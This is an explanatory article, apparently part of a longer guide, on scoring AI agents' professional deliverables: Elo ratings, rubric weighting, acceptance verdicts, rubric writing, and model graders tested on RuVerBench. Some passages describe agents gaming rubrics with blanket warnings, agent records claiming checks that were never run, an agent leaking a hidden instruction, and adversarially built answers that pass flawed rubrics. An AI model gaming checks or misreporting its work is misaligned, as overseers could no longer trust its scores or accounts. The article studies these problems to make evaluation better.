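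Here a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. To get from a win rate to a difference in ratings, one solves the equation for *Ra* − *Rb*:

*Ra* − *Rb* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

An agent with a win rate of 48% has an Elo rating about 14 points below its opponent's, since 400 × log₁₀(0.48/0.52) ≈ −13.9. In a ranking, this gap looks larger than the difference a user would notice.

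For RLI, Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to compare two AI deliverables, with the freelancer's alongside, and judge which was closer to being acceptable and which had the higher overall quality. If both agents completed the project, the one with higher quality wins the comparison. Otherwise, the one closer to acceptable wins. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on at least ten projects, then used a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to find the ratings that best fit all the results, including the comparisons with the freelancers.

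Such ratings are fitted to many results at once, so they don't reproduce each one exactly. Manus, the best agent in the original test, was rated 509, and the human professionals were rated 1,000. The formula implies that Manus should match or beat a professional about 5.6% of the time, but its measured automation rate was 2.5%.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every rating wouldn't change its result. A benchmark therefore needs to fix one rating as an anchor. RLI sets the human professionals at 1,000. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning to 1,000 in AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1,600 in GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. A rating of 1,000 therefore means "as good as a professional" in RLI but "as good as GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning" in AA-Briefcase. GDPval-AA doesn't rate any human deliverables, so its ratings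 can't show how often a model matches a professional, as Brand and Burnham pointed out about an earlier version.

Elo ratings can be misleading when converted to percentages. To include AA-Briefcase in its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, but this doesn't mean the model completed half the tasks.

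### Adding up a rubric

A grader who uses a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion. If *s* is 1 for a criterion that the deliverable meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of the criterion, the score is

Σ*w*·*s* / Σ*w*.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to reward models during training. When all weights are equal, the score is the share of criteria met.

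An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Two agents value a company for a buyer, and the rubric has ten criteria. A correct final figure has weight 5. The other nine criteria, such as stating the assumptions and naming the sources, have weight 1 each. Deliverable A meets all nine but has the wrong figure, while Deliverable B has the right figure and meets five of the nine.

| Scoring rule | Deliverable A | Deliverable B |
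|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Final figure has weight 5 | 9/14 = 64% | 10/14 = 71% |
| Every criterion must be met | Fail | Fail |

The grader's verdicts are the same in every row, but the winner changes. If the final figure has weight *w*, A scores 9/(9 + *w*) and B scores (5 + *w*)/(9 + *w*), so they tie at a weight of 4. A designer who chose 3 would put A ahead. Even at a weight of 5, A gets 64% for a valuation with the wrong value, though few buyers would consider that work nearly two-thirds done.

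Designers can check a rubric's weights by asking experts to give some deliverables an overall mark, then seeing whether the weights lead to similar scores. They can also estimate missing weights from such marks, as *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on software for grading with rubrics, does for a collection of chemistry exams. A regression on the teaching assistants' marks produced weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions these explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks.

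A rubric can also include penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch give faults negative weights and add up the weights as before, but divide by the positive weights only. They then raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. If the company valuation rubric had a penalty of −5 for invented data and B contained some, B's score would fall from 10/14 to 5/14, or 36%.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

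The weighted score gives *partial credit*, since a deliverable can earn points without meeting every criterion. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one missed criterion fails the whole task. Artificial Analysis applies this rule to GDP.pdf, Surge AI's benchmark of questions about long professional documents. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, models must identify which subtypes of a connective-tissue disorder are linked to a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven criteria but failed the task because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, met every criterion in 33.4% of its attempts.

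Many answers can be nearly right even when the pass rate is this low. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* criteria with probability *p*ⁿ. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, so a model that met 92% of the criteria would pass only about 34% of the tasks. The formula is only approximate because failures tend to occur together, as when one misunderstanding causes a model to miss several criteria. Still, adding criteria makes an all-or-nothing benchmark harder even when the tasks stay the same. A single wrong verdict from the grader can also fail a perfect deliverable.

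Partial credit also depends on how finely the rubric divides its criteria. If a designer splits one criterion about charts into three, charts count three times as much in an equally weighted score. The all-or-nothing result stays the same as long as the three new criteria together require what the old one did.

An average with partial credit shows how much of the required work an agent did, but not how that work was distributed across tasks. An agent that does half its tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely scores 50%, and so does one that meets half the criteria in every task. The first agent would save its user a lot of work, while the second would leave every job unfinished.

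All-or-nothing scoring is closer to how often someone can use the result without repairing it, but only if every criterion is necessary and the rubric leaves out nothing important. If one criterion requires a certain chart title, work that most clients would accept can fail for lacking it. It helps to report both figures, as Artificial Analysis does by publishing the average share of criteria met in each field alongside the all-or-nothing rate.

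Some benchmarks make only certain requirements compulsory. In FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any "blocking check". In the company valuation, making the final figure compulsory would reduce A's score to zero and leave B's at 71%. This rule fits the buyer's situation better than any of the three in the table, because tidy assumptions can't make up for a wrong price. Compulsory requirements make sense when failing one makes the rest of the work worthless.

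### Asking whether a client would accept the work

Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics and asked evaluators to judge each deliverable as a whole. An evaluator reads the brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable and then inspects the agent's, usually within 20 minutes. The evaluator writes a justification and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
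2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the standard for verdict 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's.

The majority of evaluators decides the verdict, and the automation rate is the share of projects with verdict 2 or 3. Evaluators are meant to imagine a reasonable client so that their own tastes don't affect the decision. They also allow for what Mazeika and colleagues call a "zone of acceptable error". If the freelancer's work has small flaws or lacks something minor, evaluators have to forgive similar faults in the agent's work, so the standard varies with how careful the freelancer was.

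The verdicts don't fit every case neatly. An agent's floor plan could be slightly worse than the freelancer's, and so fail the comparison in verdict 2, but still be good enough for a reasonable client to accept. Such cases hardly mattered while most deliverables had glaring faults. As agents improve, more of their work will be like this, and the automation rate will depend more on how evaluators interpret the instructions.

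Mazeika and colleagues checked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. Two of them also graded one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects to look for work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, more than twice the best agent's automation rate at the time.

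Acceptance also allows the results to be expressed in money. *Dollars earned* is the total that the freelancers charged for the projects an agent completed. The original results show that the ranking depends on the measure:

| Agent, October 2025 | Automation rate | Elo rating | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
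| GPT-5, command line | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 and earned $322 less. Such differences mean little because each agent completed only two to six projects. The Elo ratings also use comparisons between failed deliverables, so they can show that one agent came closer to acceptable work than another.

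Mazeika and colleagues also measure *autoflation*, the fall in the cost of the whole collection if a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each project. If *H* is the freelancer's price and *A* is the cost of the cheapest AI agent that completes the project, it equals

1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ*H*.

When no agent completes a project, *A* is infinite and the buyer pays the freelancer. Scale AI's leaderboard has a similar measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage a single agent saves on each project. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one project costs $10,000 and another $100, and the only agent completes the cheaper one for $2. Autoflation is about 1%, because the buyer saves $98 out of $10,100. Average cost savings are 49%, because the agent saves 98% on one project and nothing on the other. Neither measure includes the cost of checking whether the agent's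 work is acceptable, which would be substantial for a buyer who has to review every deliverable.

### Relative and absolute scores

Win rates and Elo ratings are *relative* scores because they depend on the opponent. Program checks, rubric scores and acceptance rates are *absolute* because they measure the work against a standard that doesn't change when a new model appears. GDPval's win rate has features of both. The opponent is always a professional's deliverable, so the standard is fixed, but the experts only say which deliverable they prefer.

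A deliverable can lose such a comparison and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. These experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In about 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's work, contrary to the original verdict. The remaining deliverables, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a client could have used its work.

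Relative scores are most useful when absolute ones no longer separate the models. This happens when nearly all the agents fail, as in RLI's first test, and will happen again if they all succeed. Even when every deliverable is acceptable, graders can still prefer one to another. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models to keep the comparison informative. The scores would then show which model is better, but no longer how it compares with a professional.

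A ranking can also stay mostly accurate when the grader is too lenient towards every model. The Center for AI Safety built a model grader for RLI and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. Its ranking of the models still closely matched the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But it understated the difference between these two models. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, while the model grader accepted only 5% more.

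In AA-Briefcase, graders check deliverables against a rubric and also compare them with each other on the quality of the analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated wins and losses so that it can combine both kinds of score into one Elo rating. This gives credit for both correct and well-presented work, but the rating doesn't show what share of the criteria a model met. A model could rise in the ranking because its slides look better, so readers need the separate results too.

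A company that wants to replace a freelancer needs an acceptance rate, preferably for projects like its own. If it only has to choose between AI models, comparisons between them are more useful. Developers who want to improve a model learn more from a rubric, since it shows which requirements the model missed. One round of grading can serve several purposes. For example, Mazeika and colleagues use the evaluators' verdicts on agents and freelancers for both the automation rate and the Elo ratings.

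## Writing the rubric

Professionals can often tell at a glance whether a piece of work is good. A grader without that expertise, or an AI model, needs the reasons listed one by one, and writing them down takes a long time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to finish, and this was the slowest part of building the benchmark.

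### From a finished job to a list of criteria

The easiest starting point is a deliverable that a client has accepted. For each part of it, the rubric's writer asks whether the client would have sent the work back if that part had been missing or wrong. Each reason for rejection becomes a draft criterion. The client with the flat would reject a toilet in the wrong place, a drawing that isn't to scale, or a layout in which the sofa blocks the door to the veranda, but would hardly notice a different font.

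A finished deliverable also contains its author's own choices. If the freelancer put the desk under the window, a criterion that requires this will fail good layouts that put it elsewhere. Some of SWE-bench's hidden tests similarly reject working solutions that differ from the original one. The rubric's writer therefore has to compare the draft with the brief and delete any requirement that comes from neither the brief nor normal professional practice.

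*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) was stricter and had annotators write criteria from the instruction alone, so they could not tailor the rubric to an answer they liked. This works for short chat requests. For a job that takes 29 hours, someone who has never seen the finished work will probably forget some criteria, so it seems better to write the rubric from a deliverable and then check it against the brief.

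Someone else then needs to review the list. For each paper in PaperBench, two research engineers wrote a first draft, colleagues revised it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it, often over several rounds. Where the paper left something open, the author's clarification went into an addendum that the agent received with the paper. This gave the agent the information it needed to satisfy the rubric, which it never saw.

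### Rewriting bad criteria

*Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's research group Seed, has three rules for criteria. A criterion must cover a single requirement, be clearly true or false of the answer, and name the concrete content that the answer should contain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also want each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it, and no two criteria to check the same thing. The following examples, invented for the flat and for the company valuation, break these rules and then follow them:

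| First draft | What goes wrong | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "The bathroom designs are complete and follow the client's wishes." | It combines several conditions, and graders have to guess which wishes count. | "The package contains three bathroom designs." "In all three, the toilet is wall-hung." "In all three, the toilet is in the spot that the client marked." "Every design has a view from above." |
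| "The outlets are in sensible places." | Two graders can disagree about what is sensible. | "No outlet is behind a wardrobe or other tall furniture." "Every desk and bedside table has an outlet within three feet." |
| "The valuation uses the most up-to-date share price." | The right answer changes every trading day, and the criterion names no source. | "The valuation uses the closing price on 30 June 2026, which is $41.20 in the client's price file." |

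A rubric that asks for the "most up-to-date" information needs to give a date, or graders can't check whether an answer meets it. Agents that ran in July and September could both follow the instruction and use different prices, and a grader in December would find a third. The date also has to appear in the brief, for example as "value the company as of 30 June 2026". Otherwise an agent that looks up a newer price will fail even though it did what the client asked.

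Some tasks are meant to test whether an agent can find current information. A criterion for such a task can refer to "the latest quarterly report published before the run began". The grader then needs the run's date along with the deliverable, and somebody has to find the right answer again for every new run. Scores from different months also come from slightly different tasks.

Naming a source matters even when the date is clear, because statistical offices revise their growth figures. Two agents can correctly report different figures for the same quarter, so the criterion has to specify which release counts or allow a range that includes both figures.

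Criteria that combine two conditions usually need splitting, because a grader who finds only one condition met has no correct verdict to give. But some conditions are only useful together and belong in one criterion. If an answer gives a price of 41.20 in the wrong currency, separate criteria for number and currency would give half credit for an unusable figure.

### Weights and penalties

A rubric score is a weighted share of the criteria met, so each criterion's weight has to reflect how much it matters to the client. Starace and colleagues weighted their criteria by importance, not difficulty. The two are easy to confuse, because an expert who has struggled with one part of a job may feel that it deserves more points.

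In *Xpertbench*, experts label each criterion as essential, important or optional, and give it a weight from 1 to 10. An expert who gives an optional criterion a weight of 9 should probably reconsider the label or the weight.

A rubric needs to do more than list a mandatory requirement among its other criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the answer had to name a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL) and take the form of a screenplay. The model grader found that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones or giving criteria explicit weights, so that meeting other criteria can't make up for failing a hard requirement.

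Negative weights are for errors that do harm, not for missing work. A reasonable test is whether the client would be worse off with the deliverable than without it. For example, an invented sales forecast in a valuation could lead the buyer to overpay, while omitting the forecast would only make the valuation incomplete.

A rubric should subtract points for a fault rather than award points for its absence. If it gives two points for "The report contains no invented figures", an empty file earns both. The criterion should instead be "The report contains a figure that is neither in the sources nor calculated from them", with points subtracted if this is true.

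Penalties can also repeat an ordinary criterion. Zhang and colleagues print a prompt for generating rubrics that includes an example checklist for an answer with exactly five bullet points. The checklist requires five bullet points and also lists having more or fewer than five as a pitfall. If both lines counted, an answer with six bullet points would lose credit twice for one mistake.

### PaperBench's tree of criteria

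PaperBench has between 69 and 1,963 criteria per paper, too many to weight in a single list. Starace and colleagues therefore arranged each rubric as a tree. The root is the criterion that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The nodes below it stand for individual contributions, and each divides into more specific outcomes until an expert who knows the paper could check each outcome in less than 15 minutes. The grader judges only the lowest nodes, called leaves. One leaf, for example, requires that the program rescale a reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into 32 bins.

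The grader marks each leaf as met or not met, as in an ordinary rubric. Every node above scores the weighted average of its children, and a child's weight counts only against the other children of the same node. The calculation starts at the leaves and ends at the root, whose score is the final result. A small invented tree for the flat shows how this works:

| Branch | Weight | Leaves, with their weights and verdicts | Branch score |
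|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom designs | 2 | Toilet in the marked spot (2, met); view from above in every design (1, met); three different room arrangements (1, not met) | 3/4 = 75% |
| Furniture layouts | 3 | Six layouts (1, met); every door can open in all six (1, not met) | 1/2 = 50% |
| Drawing of the old plan | 1 | Wall lengths match the measurements (1, met) | 1/1 = 100% |

The root's score is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/6, or 67%. A leaf's influence on the total is the product of its share at each level. The toilet's position makes up half of the bathroom branch, which makes up a third of the whole, so it is worth a sixth of the score.

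With a tree, designers can split a criterion without giving it more weight. If one of six layouts has a blocked door, a single leaf about doors gives no credit for the other five. If the designer turns that leaf into a node with six leaves, one per layout, the node scores 5/6 and its weight within the branch stays at 1. In an equally weighted list, the same split would make doors count six times as much.

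PaperBench has three types of leaf, each with its own evidence:

- *Code development* leaves ask whether the program appears to implement something correctly. The grader sees the source code.
- *Execution* leaves ask whether a certain step took place when the program ran. The grader sees the code and the log of the run.
- *Result match* leaves ask whether the output supports a finding of the paper. The grader sees the log and the files that the run produced, but not the source code.

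For the second and third types, PaperBench copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs it there, so the grader can tell real output from numbers the agent typed in. A submission without the script that starts this run gets zero on both types.

In principle, the result leaves would be enough, because reproducing a paper means matching its results. The other two types give partial credit to an agent that wrote correct code but never got it to run, or ran it and got different results. The tree places later steps after earlier ones but doesn't otherwise show which leaves depend on which. Starace and colleagues would like future rubrics to include these dependencies.

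### What a professional would raise unasked

A rubric based only on the client's brief gives no credit for noticing what the client missed, which is part of what clients pay professionals to do.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) post on tax work gives a clear example. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing through its own benchmark, DAYJOB: Tax, that models still need expert teaching. In one task, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether it would be better for her taxes to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. Up to $250,000 of her gain can be tax-free if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale, and both dates meet this condition. But she loses the exclusion if the sale closes after the end of August 2027, because she will then have been away for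 more than three of those five years.

Anna didn't ask about a deadline, but home sales get delayed, and any competent adviser would warn her about it. According to Surge AI, OpenAI's Astra failed to mention the deadline in all five of its attempts, and Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five. A single task is little evidence of which model gives better tax advice in general. But neither model varied between attempts, which shows that the omission wasn't random.

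A criterion such as "The advice mentions relevant risks" would be useless here, since nearly any answer would pass. The rubric needs something like "The advice tells Anna that she could lose the exclusion if the sale closes after August 2027".

It is hard to decide which points a rubric should require when the client didn't ask about them. An adviser could raise dozens, and the one who writes the rubric may favour a point that few colleagues would raise. One safeguard is to have several professionals outline the job without seeing the rubric, and to require only what most of them raise. The point should also change what the client would do, and the agent must be able to discover it from the files. In another DAYJOB task, the client believes his company works only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in the folder shows crews in five states, so it is fair to expect the agent to find this.

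An agent could also meet such criteria by adding every warning it can think of. Requiring the specific date and consequence makes this harder, and penalizing false warnings reduces the incentive.

DAYJOB: Tax has 50 tasks, and an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of a task's criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. The 95% threshold is stricter for short rubrics, because a single miss fails an attempt when there are 19 criteria or fewer. With 20 or more, an agent could overlook Anna's deadline, get everything else right and still pass, unless the deadline is compulsory.

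### Rubrics written by models

Rubrics take experts so long to write that designers would like models to do it. Starace and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that the best models of the time summarised papers well but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. Checking a model's rubric was also hard because the rubrics were so complex.

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem on 1,147 pairs of chat answers, in which people had already marked one answer as better. They chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, usually into four to six criteria. Models then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written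 themselves, or with the human one:

| Model grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The models' own rubrics helped a little, and the human ones added another 22 to 28 points for these four.

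Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models had applied their own rubrics badly by giving people both the human-written and the model-written rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, human graders chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, so the criteria themselves were at fault.

More computing power didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it wrote 32 rubrics per request instead of four. By contrast, just two human-written criteria, picked at random from each rubric, brought Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight brought it to 85.3%.

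The rubrics written by models mostly left out what a request implied. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate rather than guess it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed, so an answer that made up a 3% rate scored higher than one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted a program to translate every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric rewarded an answer that said this was unrealistic and handled a clearly defined part. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

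Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria these methods produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria "hallucinations". That term is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if two annotators didn't think of it.

The gap of more than 20 points is probably larger than a benchmark designer would see. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with misleading features, and used errors in model judges' reasoning to find some of them. The models also worked only from a short request. A designer can also give the model an accepted deliverable, as *Xpertbench* does. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer, the experts then develop them, and at least one other expert reviews every criterion. Senior experts recheck about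 30% of the tasks. This saves the experts some writing and leaves the judgment to them, although an expert who starts from a plausible draft may be less likely to notice what it lacks.

### Repairing a rubric by attacking it

RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks for bad answers that a rubric would accept and uses them to correct it. One of their examples is a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair takes place before anyone uses the rubric, in rounds:

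1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A grader checks whether the answer really meets every criterion.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric as little as possible so that it catches the defect.
5. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still intact.

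The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote directly gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one group of tests.

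The model had to write out an answer that met the rubric but was deliberately flawed. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. A designer can also test a rubric by hand, by trying to produce a deliverable that passes every criterion but that no client would accept.

The gain also depended on the model. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, accuracy on one group of tests rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. Because models also decide what counts as a defect, their mistakes can end up in the rubric. Yang and colleagues compared their rubrics only with those of other automatic methods, so the 77% doesn't measure how close they come to expert rubrics. The RubricBench figures don't measure this either, because they come from different and deliberately misleading pairs.

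### Fine or broad criteria

Someone has to decide how finely to divide a rubric. A broad criterion such as "The valuation is sound" preserves the expert's judgment, but it takes an expert to apply, and two experts may disagree. Thirty small criteria are easier to check, but a deliverable can meet nearly all of them and still be poor. For this reason, Mazeika and colleagues abandoned the Remote Labor Index's detailed rubrics.

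Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written for 65 questions. The models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. In a separate test with synthetic chat conversations, a model matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On graded scales for qualities such as helpfulness, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, though it was within one step in at least 85%. Neither test compares a broad criterion with the same criterion split into parts, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference. Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against generalizing from a test with a single yes-or-no criterion.

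PaperBench shows how a score built from many small criteria can measure the wrong thing. Of its 8,316 leaves, only 566 (about 7%) check whether the results match the paper. In the rubric for one paper, 1,815 of 1,963 leaves check that some step ran, and 22 check results. If every leaf had equal weight in a flat list, an agent could score 92% on that paper without reproducing any of its findings. The tree prevents this only if its branches have sensible weights. The choice of leaves also greatly affects the score. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on the code leaves alone and 24.4% on the full rubric.

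A practical compromise is to use narrow criteria for whatever is easy to observe and a few broad ones for whether the work serves its purpose. For the bathroom, a broad criterion might be "A contractor could build this from the drawings without asking for a missing dimension". Judging this takes trade knowledge, but two experts are more likely to agree on it than on "professional quality" because it describes a definite situation.

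Experts should also look at a few deliverables that score well on the rubric and say whether they would accept them. If they reject one, their reason is usually a criterion missing from the rubric. If they can't state the reason in one line, the rubric probably needs a broad criterion, or experts have to judge that part of the work as a whole.

How finely to split the criteria also depends on the grader. Starace and colleagues expect that a more reliable model grader will need less splitting, which would make rubrics less work to write. But replacing thirty small criteria with five broad ones changes what the score measures, so the designer would have to regrade the old deliverables before comparing them with new ones.

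## Setting up the model grader

Once the rubric is ready, evaluators choose the model that will apply it, what the model sees and which tools it can use. They also write its instructions and decide how many criteria it checks in one call (a single request to the model) and how many times it repeats each check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured the effects of several of these choices with RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests graders instead of agents.

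### How RuVerBench tests a grader

Each of RuVerBench's 2,458 items consists of an agent's output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items, the output is a research report. These reports average about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, the output is the record of an agent's work on a software project, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. These records average about 49,400 tokens, and the longest have 180 turns.

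The tasks and criteria come from four existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. A hired team and an internal group then judged every item independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, which would cost roughly $24,500 at US rates for skilled technical work.

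Plain accuracy would be a misleading score for these graders. The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a grader that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time. RuVerBench therefore uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of two hit rates:

½ × (share of met criteria that the grader marks as met + share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet).

A grader that always answers "yes" is right on 100% of the cases where the correct answer is "yes" and 0% of those where it is "no", so it scores 50, the same as guessing. Peng and colleagues calculate this score separately for four categories of criteria and average the results.

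### Which model to use

The researchers tested 18 models in the spring of 2026, mostly at high reasoning settings. The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of them, along with that of the two groups of people:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
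| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The two groups of people average 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the coding records, so the best models seem to be about as good as a person. On the coding records, however, the two groups' scores differ widely, and GPT-5.4 is still five points behind the better group. The comparison also favours the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. A mistake that both groups made therefore counts as right for them and wrong for a model that avoided it.

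How much a designer can save on the grader depends on the material it grades. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model that is free to download, is five points behind the best grader on reports but more than 15 behind on coding records. Kimi K2.6, also free to download, is much closer to the best grader on both.

A grader's overall score can also hide a weakness. On the coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning criteria but only 72.1 on tool-use criteria. On the reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 for format and 86.4 for logic. The ranking of the graders also changed somewhat with the agent whose work they judged, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 for rankings based on different coding agents. It therefore makes sense to choose a grader by trying it on the kinds of criteria and agents it will judge. It should preferably come from a different company than the agents, since graders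 can favour their own model family.

A grader doesn't have to be good at the tasks it grades. In *Xpertbench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded models that scored up to 66.2% on the professional tasks, although it scored 38.2%, the lowest of the 14 models listed. If the rubric states the correct figure, checking that an answer contains it is much easier than finding it. This advantage shrinks when a criterion calls for professional judgment.

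Under an all-or-nothing rule, even a good grader can fail many deliverables that should pass. Suppose it recognises 95% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect deliverable with 20 criteria then passes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time.

### Partial evidence and invented demands

Peng and colleagues read the graders' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error, one of which is accepting partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a certain statistical test and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, period and main conclusion but left out the required fields.

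The opposite error is to add a demand that the criterion doesn't contain. One report described how GitHub filters out suggestions that match public code. This satisfied the human annotators, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

A grader can also replace the criterion with its own standard of good behaviour. One coding task required the agent to write in Chinese. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed an agent that wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

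Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, models from the three leading companies, seldom made the same grading mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. On code, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two were more likely to overlook a missing step. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near-matches, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that grades one kind of work strictly will be as strict with another.

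### The files or the whole record

The grader can see the deliverable, the record of how the agent made it, or both. RuVerBench shows graders only the question and the final text when they grade a research report, but gives them the complete record when they grade a coding task.

Some criteria can't be judged without the record of the agent's actions. For example, one requires the agent to read a file before editing it, which can't be checked from the finished file. In another case, a user asked an agent for a secret key. The agent rightly refused, but its refusal revealed a hidden instruction it was supposed to keep private. The grader had to check whether the agent had disclosed hidden instructions, and wrongly passed the agent because it had protected the key.

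The record also contains the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong. An agent can write that it will check every wall length and then not do it. Peng and colleagues told their human annotators not to treat a plan as evidence of an action, and to look at the tool call and its result where relevant. The prompt for the model graders has no such rule, although it would be easy to add one. This omission may explain some of the graders' errors.

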